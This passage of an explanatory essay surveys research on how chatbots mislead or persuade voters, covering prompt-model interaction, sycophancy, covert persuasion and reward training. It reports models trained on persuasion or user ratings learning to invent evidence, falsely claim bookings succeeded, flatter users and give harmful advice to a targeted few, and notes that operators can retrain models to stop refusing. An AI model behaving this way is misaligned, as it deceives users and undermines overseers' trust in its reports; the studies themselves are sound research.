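Two researchers can both count correctly and reach different conclusions. One tests only Model A, finds that changing the prompt adds 60 misleading conversations, and concludes that instructions decide whether voters are misled. The other uses only the second prompt and concludes that the model decides, because Model A misleads voters in 50 more conversations per 100 than Model B.

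Dividing the credit between the prompt and the model doesn't settle the matter, because the prompt's share depends on which is changed first. The count is 5 when Model B explains both sides and 65 when Model A tries to win. Changing the prompt first raises the count by 10, and changing the model then adds 50. Changing the model first has no effect, and changing the prompt then adds all 60.

Statisticians say that two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. The size of the interaction is the difference between the two effects of the prompt:

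(65 − 5) − (15 − 5) = 50

With the numbers in the table, neither the prompt nor the model has a definite share, because the two interact. If Model A had scored 55 and 65 instead of 5 and 65, there would be no interaction. The prompt would add 10 with either model and the model would add 50 with either prompt, so each would have a definite share.

Premise 2 is partly true. A difference between models can't explain the gap between Model A's two scores, because both scores come from the same model. But the size of the gap depends on Model A itself, since the same change of prompt affects Model B much less. Readiness to follow a dishonest instruction is a property of a model, even though it doesn't show until someone gives the instruction.

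The principle also leads to contradictory conclusions. Costello and colleagues gave Grok 4 and GPT-5.2 the same instructions to promote conspiracy theories, and belief rose by 20.9 points with one model and fell by 14.0 with the other. If whatever varies while the model stays fixed cannot be due to the model, then by the same reasoning this difference cannot be due to the instructions. The model would then decide the outcome, which contradicts the claim that the instructions decide it, so the principle must be faulty.

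How much the choice of model matters depends on who is using it and for what, so averaging doesn't settle the argument for either side. Across the invented table, the prompt makes an average difference of 35 and the model an average difference of 25, but those figures assume that both prompts are equally common. If 95 of every 100 operators ask for a balanced explanation, switching everyone from Model A to Model B reduces misleading conversations from 8 per 100 to 5.5. If only half of the operators ask for one, the same switch reduces them from 35 per 100 to 10.

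Instructions affect real models less predictably. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) reused, word for word, the instruction that had worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, which was to use facts. They gave it to models arguing with Americans about the minimum wage or college tuition for illegal immigrants. Their first experiment, in August 2025, measured how many more people took the chatbot's side than in a group that had no such conversation.

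| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 points | 19.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 points | 18.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 points | 15.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 points | 12.7 points |

The gains for the first three models are small enough to be chance. GPT-4.1's loss of 4.4 points probably isn't, as it is more than two and a half times its standard error. From this experiment and a second one on newer models, Chen and colleagues conclude that the instruction makes Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT considerably less so. This experiment covered only two issues, compared with 707 in the British study, and Americans may respond differently from Britons. Still, an operator who had read only the British study, in which the instruction helped GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, would have made GPT-4.1 less persuasive by following its advice.

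A weaker version of the argument holds. The same model can often be used for opposite purposes, but models differ in what they will do when told to mislead. Predicting whether a chatbot will mislead anyone therefore requires knowing both its model and its instructions.

Operators can, however, switch models. In the invented table, a campaign that wants to mislead voters will try Model B, find it unhelpful and switch to Model A. A real campaign could do the same if GPT-5.2 refused and Grok 4 didn't. It could also retrain a model to stop refusing, as FAR.AI did with GPT-4o, or take a small open model and add a second one to pick its replies. A developer's safeguards protect the people who talk to that developer's model, and they make deception less convenient for everyone else. But while compliant models remain easy to get, a determined operator will usually be able to get a model to do what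 it wants.

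## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreement or approval

A model can also learn to mislead people when neither its developer nor its operator wants it to. Its training might reward it for high user ratings or for how far it moves a listener's opinion. If false or flattering replies score well, the model will produce more of them.

The reward is therefore a third possible cause, alongside basic design and instructions. The developer chooses it, and its effects become part of the model. If an honest voter guide uses another company's model that was trained on approval, it also gets whatever habits that training rewarded.

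Sycophancy is the habit of agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced it to a few attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. These heads pick up the user's stated opinion early in the calculation, and it then biases the answer. Disabling them greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. This places the habit in the trained network but doesn't show which stage of training put it there.

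### A prosecutor that learned to invent evidence

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested what a reward for persuasion does by training models to win a courtroom game. The game used 1,221 cases heard between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's Central Criminal Court. One language model played the prosecutor and another played a juror. The prosecutor received a list of the evidence, which the juror couldn't see, and had three rounds to argue for a conviction. After each round, the juror replied and estimated the probability that the defendant was guilty.

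The fixed list of evidence makes invented evidence easy to detect, because any witness, object or document that appears in neither the list nor the case description is made up. In an open argument about a school tax, by contrast, a checker would need to know a lot about schools to spot a made-up fact.

The prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, small open models from 2025 with about four and eight billion parameters. The juror was a larger model from the same family, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. In some games it was neutral, with an initial belief in guilt of 0.5. In others it was stubborn, starting at 0.1 with instructions to demand overwhelming proof. The prosecutor's reward was:

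reward = juror's final belief − juror's initial belief + 0.1 × format score

The format score rewarded the model for setting out its reasoning and argument in the required form. The training algorithm compared several attempts at the same case and made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The researchers trained the model for 100 steps on 1,121 cases and kept the remaining 100 cases for testing.

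Training made the prosecutors much more persuasive. Against the stubborn juror, the 4B model's average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86, so the juror typically ended at about 0.96 instead of 0.59. The 8B model's average shift rose from 0.37 to 0.86. Over the same period, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. By the end, the 4B model was inventing evidence in nearly every game against the stubborn juror and in 73 percent of games against the neutral one.

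In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first round, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45 and pointed out that there was no eyewitness and no confession. In the second round, the trained 4B model cited a confession in one defendant's handwriting and surveillance video from a public house. Neither was on the list, and no court before 1914 had surveillance video. The model's reply addressed the juror's objection directly, which would be good in a deliberation if the reply were true.

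After the courtroom training, both models also invented more claims in two kinds of conversation they had not trained on. In one, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy. The 8B model's count of invented claims more than doubled.

All this happened even though the prompt told the prosecutor to "be honest about what you present". A similar instruction removed most of GPT-4o's ability to promote conspiracy theories. However, the prosecutors were being trained with a reward that did not depend on honesty, while GPT-4o was not being trained during its conversations.

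### Why the reward favours invention

The reward depends only on the juror's two beliefs and a format score. A prosecutor who moves the juror's belief from 0.1 to 0.9 with a constable's testimony therefore scores the same as one who does so with a forged note. Even though nobody asked for forgery, training will favour it if it works more often.

Cheng and You also defined their reward as the gain from persuasion. They took the idea from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how a sender can influence a receiver by choosing what to reveal. In the theory, the sender publicly commits to a rule for choosing signals, so the receiver knows how to interpret them. A language model that can write any text is not bound by such a commitment.

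Wei and colleagues also analysed 8,800 games, played under various prompts, to see which of 42 persuasive tactics were associated with success. They considered 11 of the tactics misaligned. After adjusting for differences between cases and set-ups, they found that distorting real evidence, dictating what the juror should believe and giving false information were among the tactics most strongly associated with convincing the juror. Logical argument was also associated with success. These are correlations, but they suggest that honest methods were available and that the reward did not favour them.

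Some of the inventions may have been errors rather than lies. The researchers collected invented claims from different stages of training and asked the models whether each was a true fact about the case. In one version the model saw the case and the evidence, and in the other a judge interrupted the model's own argument to ask. Inventions from later in training were easier to recognise, but the models became worse at recognising inventions as training went on. They also made more mistakes when interrupted during an argument than when just shown the case and the evidence.

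A model that accepts its own invention as fact isn't lying in the ordinary sense. The courtroom version can't show that the model believes what it invented, though, because a model trained to win as prosecutor might also deliberately mislead the judge who interrupts. Mistakes in the plain version are better evidence of confusion, since the model had no case to defend. Either way, someone who changes their mind because of a forged confession has been misled, so a developer who looks only for deliberate lies will miss part of the problem.

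### How large a penalty has to be

The obvious remedy is to subtract something from the reward when the model invents evidence. An example with invented numbers shows how much. Suppose an honest message moves the juror from 0.1 to 0.6 and a fabricated one moves the juror from 0.1 to 0.9. Ignoring the format score, the rewards are:

honest: 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5

fabricated: 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8

With a penalty of 0.2, fabrication still earns a reward of 0.6, which is more than honesty earns. At 0.3 the two rewards are equal, and above 0.3 honesty earns more.

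That assumes a perfect checker. If the checker catches only three-quarters of fabrications, the average penalty for fabricating is 0.75 times the stated one, which must therefore exceed 0.3 ÷ 0.75 = 0.4. If the checker also wrongly flags one honest message in ten, the threshold rises to 0.3 ÷ (0.75 − 0.1), or about 0.46. A large penalty deters fabrication more reliably, but with an unreliable checker it also punishes many honest arguments.

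Wei and colleagues applied a penalty of 0.3 for each kind of misaligned tactic that a second model found in a game. They combined this penalty with a prompt listing the permitted and forbidden tactics and with preliminary training on 614 example games that contained no forbidden tactics. The table shows their reported reductions in misaligned tactics per game.

| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
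| List of tactics in the prompt, before reward training | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| List and the model's own clean examples, before reward training | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| List and clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini, before reward training | 45.1% | 16.4% |
| List and penalty, after reward training | 56.7% | 55.3% |
| List, GPT-5.4-mini examples and penalty, after reward training | 72.1% | 60.5% |

The first three remedies didn't last once the researchers trained the models on belief change alone. Misaligned tactics quickly returned, although the models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini used them somewhat less. Some models correctly identified in their reasoning which tactics the prompt forbade and then used them anyway.

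The penalty kept working, but it limited how persuasive the models became. With the list and the penalty, the shift in belief grew by only about a quarter during training. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's examples raised this growth to 31 percent for the smaller model and 48.5 percent for the larger, probably because the examples gave the models effective honest arguments. With all three, the models balanced persuasiveness and honesty about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, which are much stronger models.

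After being taught to recognise fabrications, the models did so almost perfectly but used about as many misaligned tactics as before. This makes sense if the reward was the problem, since a prosecutor who can recognise a forged note still gains by presenting it.

The penalty reduced coercive tactics more than distortions of the evidence, possibly because it applied only once per kind of tactic. A model that had already invented one witness received no further penalty for inventing five more. A penalty for each false claim might work better, but the researchers didn't test one.

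Even the cleaned-up prosecutors could be manipulative by other standards. The 31 permitted tactics include appeals to guilt and fear, time pressure, and telling people what confirms their existing beliefs. Google DeepMind's researchers counted appeals to guilt and fear as manipulative in their own experiment. The prosecutors could also leave out evidence that favoured the defendant, since the game consisted of choosing what to reveal.

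The study's main limitation is that the persuaded party was a language model. It was told in its prompt that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so it had little reason to doubt the handwritten note. A human juror would hear from the defence and might ask to see the note. In the large British study of political persuasion, falsehoods didn't seem to be what persuaded people, so fabrication may be much less effective with a human audience.

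The result still matters to developers because simulated listeners are far cheaper than real ones. A model trained on a gullible listener learns whatever works on that listener and may keep doing it with people, even if it works less well on them. Checking the simulation only partly addresses this problem. Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 conversations, and the reviewers generally found the simulated listener's changes of mind reasonable, but this doesn't show that they would have changed their own minds.

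### From raters' preferences to a habit of agreeing

Many developers reward a chatbot for replies that people prefer, though few reward it for winning an argument. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model predicts which replies people would prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when rewarding preferred replies produces flattery.

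In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly training shifts the model's responses. Suppose a voter tells a chatbot that the school has no money to spare, which is false. Before training, the model agrees in 20 conversations out of 100 and corrects the voter in the other 80. If raters' preferences give agreement four times the weight of correction, the ratio of agreement to correction becomes 20 × 4 to 80, so the model now agrees half the time. If correction gets four times the weight instead, the ratio is 20 to 320, and the model agrees only about 6 percent of the time.

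The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. With the same fourfold weight, a model that started out agreeing in only one conversation out of 100 would reach about 4 percent. Training amplifies an existing tendency, so a model with high confidence in the facts is less likely to learn to flatter.

To measure how often rewards favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The replies that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Corrections scored higher on the rest, so training on human preferences doesn't make flattery inevitable.

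They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common on questions where the reward favoured it, and rarer on the others. This is good evidence that the reward drives the change, because the model writing the replies stayed the same.

The researchers also derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement. If all agreeing replies have one score and all correcting replies another, the penalty equals the gap between the two scores, as in the courtroom example. Knowing when to apply it is difficult because someone has to determine that the user is wrong, and a detector has to tell agreement from politeness. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty in training, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

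Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistakes are an important cause, the problem should be worst when the person who asks the question also rates the answer.

Preference training may also shape how a model addresses people. Dönmez and Falenska found that their models' arguments on an online forum were full of expressions of trust. They also checked whether replies echoed the social signals in the original post. GPT-3.5-turbo echoed support, knowledge and similarity more strongly than human comments that had changed the poster's mind. But the three models together were 47 percent less likely than those comments to convey knowledge and 39 percent less likely to express similarity, the two signals most closely linked to success among humans.

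The crowdworkers still preferred GPT-3.5-turbo's arguments, and most of them agreed with 92 of its 100 comments, compared with 66 of the human ones. If developers train models on judgements like these, they will reward an agreeable manner whether or not the argument is better. Dönmez and Falenska also cite differences between the two chat models and Mistral-7B-instruct as a sign of what preference training does, but models from different companies differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence.

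### Training on users' own ratings

A developer can also train on users' thumbs up and thumbs down instead of ratings from paid raters. User ratings are free and plentiful, and they measure something a business cares about. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what could go wrong with this approach, using simulated users and mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model since superseded. The model had already had safety training and initially behaved well in most of the test situations.

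In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot reported it. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of travelling. In another setting, users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions, and the chatbot learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme ones. A therapy chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training, and Google's Gemma-2 models developed them too.

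A model can learn to give harmful advice even when very few users reward it. In one experiment, the researchers made only 2 percent of the therapy users willing to do so. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful advice, while behaving properly with everyone else. Averages easily hide this kind of behaviour, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the one before training.

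The remedies had limited success. Mixing safety examples into the training data, even as three-quarters of it, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the resulting chatbot no longer lied about successful bookings but discouraged people from booking at all, which is harder to notice.

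Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble, and used other language models to supply the ratings. They admit that one of their four settings, in which users' later ratings depended on whether those users had taken a harmful action, was unrealistic. So the experiment doesn't measure how often training on real users would produce such behaviour. But it shows that rewarding a model only for satisfying users can make it deceptive, and that a small group of users can be enough to cause this.

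### Whether flattery changes minds

A flattering chatbot isn't necessarily persuasive. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had British participants talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The model, which OpenAI has since retired, had a reputation for flattery, and in April 2025 the company withdrew one update to it for being too sycophantic.

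The researchers told the model to maintain either that feminism had not gone far enough or that it had gone too far, or they gave it no position. They never told it to persuade anyone. The study had 616 participants, including a control group who recorded their views without using a chatbot. The table shows how opinions moved compared with the control group, on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far), and how often another model judged the conversation sycophantic.

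| Position given to GPT-4o | Change in opinion | Sycophantic conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | −0.96 | 87.4% |
| None | −0.37 | 98.2% |
| Too far | +0.38 | 86.9% |

Sycophancy here included softening disagreement until it no longer challenged the user. It was most common when the model had no position to defend, which suggests that the model learned the habit in training and that instructions only partly suppressed it. The shift in the middle row also shows that a model can influence opinion even when its prompt gives it no position.

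Sycophantic conversations didn't change opinions more than the others, though people found them more pleasant and persuasive and felt that the chatbot agreed with them more. Frantzi and colleagues conclude that flattery and persuasion are separate processes, but the evidence is limited. They observed sycophancy instead of assigning it, and only about one conversation in ten lacked it. Their estimate of its effect on opinion was −0.05 points with a standard error of 0.25, so the true effect could plausibly lie between about −0.5 and +0.4. That range includes effects as large as two of the three shifts in the table. The effect also didn't vary significantly with people's initial opinions (p = 0.154).

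The study's most worrying result for deliberation is that, when the model defended the view that feminism had gone too far, it engaged with the reasons of 91.7 percent of people who already agreed but only 24.5 percent of those who disagreed. Otherwise, it tended to hedge or change the subject. It praised users' insights in nearly all conversations, and people rated its persuasiveness about the same whichever position it took. Someone could therefore leave thinking they had had a good discussion even though the chatbot had never answered their main objection.

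Other evidence is more reassuring. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people tasks drawn from a set of 30, including investing money, forecasting the stock market and judging public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Even so, people with opposite leanings who used the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3 percent had predicted that the advice would drive them further apart.

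When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the gap in arguments grew to 59 percentage points and people converged less. They still didn't end up significantly further apart than people without a chatbot, probably because even slanted advice contained useful information. On tasks with correct answers, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, and people converged more when it stated more facts and gave more opposing arguments.

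The two sides also disagree about whether users prefer sycophantic chatbots. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, which would give developers a reason to train for flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann found that users considered the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Both findings can be right if people like agreement only up to a point. In that case, market pressure would discourage extreme flattery but would not produce candid chatbots.

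### How agreement misleads without a message

Unlike a campaign chatbot, which promotes a particular conclusion, a chatbot trained on approval can support any opinion about the school tax that pleases the user. In Habermas's terms, the result fixed in advance is the user's approval. This can damage deliberation even if everything the chatbot says is true, because the user's own guess determines which evidence the chatbot presents.

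*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains how a sycophantic chatbot misleads even a perfectly rational person. Suppose a voter thinks the school's budget is equally likely to be stretched or comfortable. In a stretched budget, 80 percent of the lines look tight, and in a comfortable one 40 percent do. The voter tells the chatbot they suspect money is short, and it finds three tight lines. If it had picked them at random, the odds that the budget is stretched would be 0.8³ to 0.4³, or 8 to 1, and the voter should be 89 percent sure.

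But the chatbot looked for tight lines and would have found three whether the budget was tight or comfortable, so the voter has learned nothing and should still be at 50 percent. If a neighbour had suspected that the budget was comfortable, the chatbot would have supplied three comfortable lines and the neighbour would have become confident of the opposite, though nobody intended either message.

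Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people using GPT-5.1, a model that has since been superseded. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them. The chatbot gave them two more examples as they worked. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "increasing by two" and receives 8, 10, 12 will grow more confident in a wrong answer.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule |
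|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Told to praise the participant, examples left to the model | 11.8% |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot did no better than the one researchers told to confirm participants' guesses. Praise alone doesn't seem to have been the problem, since participants who received it did no worse than those with the ordinary chatbot. It's unclear whether contradicting guesses helped, because its advantage over confirming them could be due to chance (p = 0.143). Participants did best with examples that didn't depend on their guesses.

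The errors can build up over a long conversation. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates 100 rounds of conversation between a chatbot and a rational user who starts out undecided. With an impartial chatbot, the user almost never became confident of something false. The rate of false confidence rose with the chatbot's sycophancy and reached one half, the same as chance, when the chatbot was completely sycophantic.

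Differences in the users' situations may explain why these results seem to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's. In the number game, the chatbot's examples were the only new evidence, and people could not know that their guesses had influenced the selection. The people making decisions about money and policy still received some opposing arguments, and may have discounted the flattery. Those who used AI at least weekly converged more, which fits that explanation. A voter can partly protect against the problem by asking for the whole budget, or for the strongest facts on each side, before telling the chatbot what they suspect.

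## How the setting of a conversation changes its influence

The setting of a conversation between a voter and a chatbot includes what the voter tells the chatbot before asking a question, the length and speed of the answers, whether the chatbot argues openly, how often the subject comes up, and whether the voter argues back. Operators can change several of these without retraining the model, and experiments from 2026 suggest that together they can change a chatbot's influence by a factor of about ten.

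### Volume and speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and skilled people change opinions. British participants rated a policy on the usual 100-point scale before and after a typed conversation, and the researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations across four experiments, three on opinions and one on donations. The AI persuaders were six versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, most of them since superseded. On policy questions, the researchers told the AI systems to provide facts, the instruction that had been most effective in the 2025 British study.

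The researchers gave the human side several advantages. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policies for debate, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Other persuaders had qualified through a tournament that began with 1,154 members of the public.

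| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the original 56 debaters spent two four-hour coaching sessions using a tool that let them question the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 percent more checkable claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough that it could have been due to chance (p = 0.20).

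An elite debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. When the researchers shortened the AI's replies to about 55 words and delayed them to about 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0. The true difference could plausibly lie between −1.7 and +1.6 points, so the restricted AI and the coached debaters were about equally persuasive.

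Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the quantity of information it can deliver, and several findings support this. The restriction cut the average number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, nearly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood. Across 13 groups of conversations, with both human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

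The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, however. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54 percent, to only about 4.6 per conversation. The slowed AI made about 12 and did no better. Perhaps the debaters chose their claims more skilfully, or the wait between messages weakened the AI. The researchers changed length and delay together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

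In the final experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, each tried to persuade people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. The experiment didn't include a slowed version of Claude, so it doesn't show whether volume mattered as much for donations as for opinions. When the researchers offered the same people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, the earlier conversations with Claude and the canvassers had no detectable effect on how much people gave.

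### Informed or flooded

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why answers with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim might persuade people a little more. A longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. Or people might take a long list as a sign that the case is strong. If either of the first two is right, a voter who changes their mind about the school tax may be responding to reasons. If people are going by the length of the list, the chatbot is bypassing their judgement, even if every item is true. Researchers could test this by adding true but irrelevant claims to an answer. If the additions made the answer more persuasive, people would be responding at least partly to length.

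In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford argues that models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and that backing up claims with facts matters more than psychological tricks. If so, a persuasive chatbot might leave voters better informed than a campaign leaflet would.

That depends on whether people can tell good claims from bad ones, and in the contest with human persuaders they mostly couldn't. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Feeling that they had learned a lot was also associated as strongly with false claims as with true ones. So when participants say they learned something, that is poor evidence that the chatbot informed them.

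Participants had little opportunity to check the claims. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims would have arrived about once every 23 seconds. As participants in a paid survey, they also had less reason to check than a voter facing a higher tax bill.

Whether a chatbot's many claims are better or worse than what they replace depends on their accuracy, which varied widely. Some models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if audiences can't screen out falsehoods, accuracy will depend mainly on the people who build and deploy the systems. The choice of model and instructions therefore matters more when a chatbot makes many claims quickly, because listeners are less able to catch the false ones.

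An operator who wants voters to deliberate could limit the length of answers. A guide that gave the four most important facts about the school tax, then let the voter respond, would leave time to check all four or object. The experiment suggests that this limit would make the guide less persuasive, but an honest operator shouldn't mind that. The guide could still be unfair, because the four facts could all favor one side.

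### Arguments slipped into everyday use

In those experiments, every participant had agreed to discuss a set topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to persuade, much like the homework chatbot that slips in arguments for a reading specialist.

The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot with web search, voice and other common features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. The default model was DeepSeek V3.2, since superseded, and participants could switch to Claude Sonnet 5. After about four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. In one group, the chatbot spent the next eight weeks, in August and September 2026, covertly arguing against each person's position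 on universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. The researchers instructed it to raise the subject only when a conversation offered a natural opening, at most once per conversation, and in one or two sentences.

The other two groups used the same chatbot without that instruction. At the end, one of these groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their position.

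| Measure of change towards the side the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for payments of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. The researchers had predicted its direction and used a test that counts only shifts in that direction, which gave p = 0.025. On the question about $1,500 a month, the estimated shift of 1 point could easily be due to chance.

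Suppose that, before a town votes on the school tax, 2,000 opponents of the tax use a chatbot that favours it. A shift of 21 percentage points would win over 420 of them. A shift of 1 point would win over 20, which would change the result only if the vote were very close.

### Why the covert effect was so small

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter basic income. They chose the subject because people often ask chatbots about jobs and money, which can lead naturally to it. But after five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story to the daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for users in all three groups. Even so, 40 percent of the covert group never encountered basic income, and it came up in only about 3.4 percent of that group's conversations.

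Rarity explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who had heard the chatbot argue its assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only those people, its average effect on them was about twice the overall figure:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. Timing probably explains some of the remaining gap, because people gave their opinions right after the overt conversation but might have heard a covert argument weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those who heard the argument was 0.14. This figure is rough because the researchers hadn't planned the comparison and these people weren't a random subset.

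The arguments were also shorter in the covert conversations, where the sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. Hearing the argument more often didn't seem to make it more persuasive. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

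An earlier test on the same platform suggests how much it matters who chooses the subject. In July 2026, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly instructed to argue to some people that social media benefits mental health and to give others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations more than the balanced one, about five times the eight-week effect found for basic income. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks and was no longer statistically significant after nine.

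The chatbot concealed its aim in both tests, so concealment alone can't explain why the basic income effect was so small. The tests also differed in subject and in how much the chatbot could say, so the assigned topic can't account for the whole difference in effect. But for someone running a covert campaign, an established topic and room to say more go together, because a person who has brought up a subject expects the chatbot to talk about it at length.

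The homework chatbot and the disguised voter guide therefore pose different risks. A parent who wants reading exercises might see one sentence about the school tax in a month. Someone who asks the guide about the tax has already raised the subject, so the guide's one-sided selection of facts can shape the entire conversation. The parent can still object to the operator's hidden aim, however little their opinion changed.

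### What users noticed, and what the study leaves open

Velez and colleagues argue that a company using covert persuasion would also risk losing customers, especially if it pushed harder. People in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

The evidence for that commercial risk is fairly weak. The differences were about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. The covert group sent about as many messages during the eight weeks as the others and trusted the chatbot about as much. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, so they may have been more alert than ordinary customers.

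Audits are a better protection. A covert argument has to appear in the chatbot's answers, so outsiders could regularly send it the same questions and look for a change. An operator could make this harder by giving the chatbot the instruction only for some users, as the researchers did. Auditors would then need accounts similar to those users' accounts.

The study covered only basic income, which few Americans feel strongly about. Velez and colleagues expect covert persuasion to have even less effect on polarised issues or in a prominent election, because people's opinions are firmer. That is plausible, but many local questions are more like basic income. For example, a voter who has never thought about reading specialists may not have a firm opinion about them.

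A chatbot that leaned the same way on many subjects would have far more chances to influence users than one that promoted a single policy only when it came up. It would also leave more evidence for auditors to find. The experiment doesn't show whether many small nudges would add up to a general shift to the left or right. The researchers changed only the system prompt, but a company could go further by retraining its model to persuade.

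The most important gap concerns people who ask for advice. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01 percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day would receive about a thousand such requests. These users would be asking for the chatbot's opinion on the very question it was meant to influence, which hardly ever happened in the covert experiment.

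### Whether people argue back

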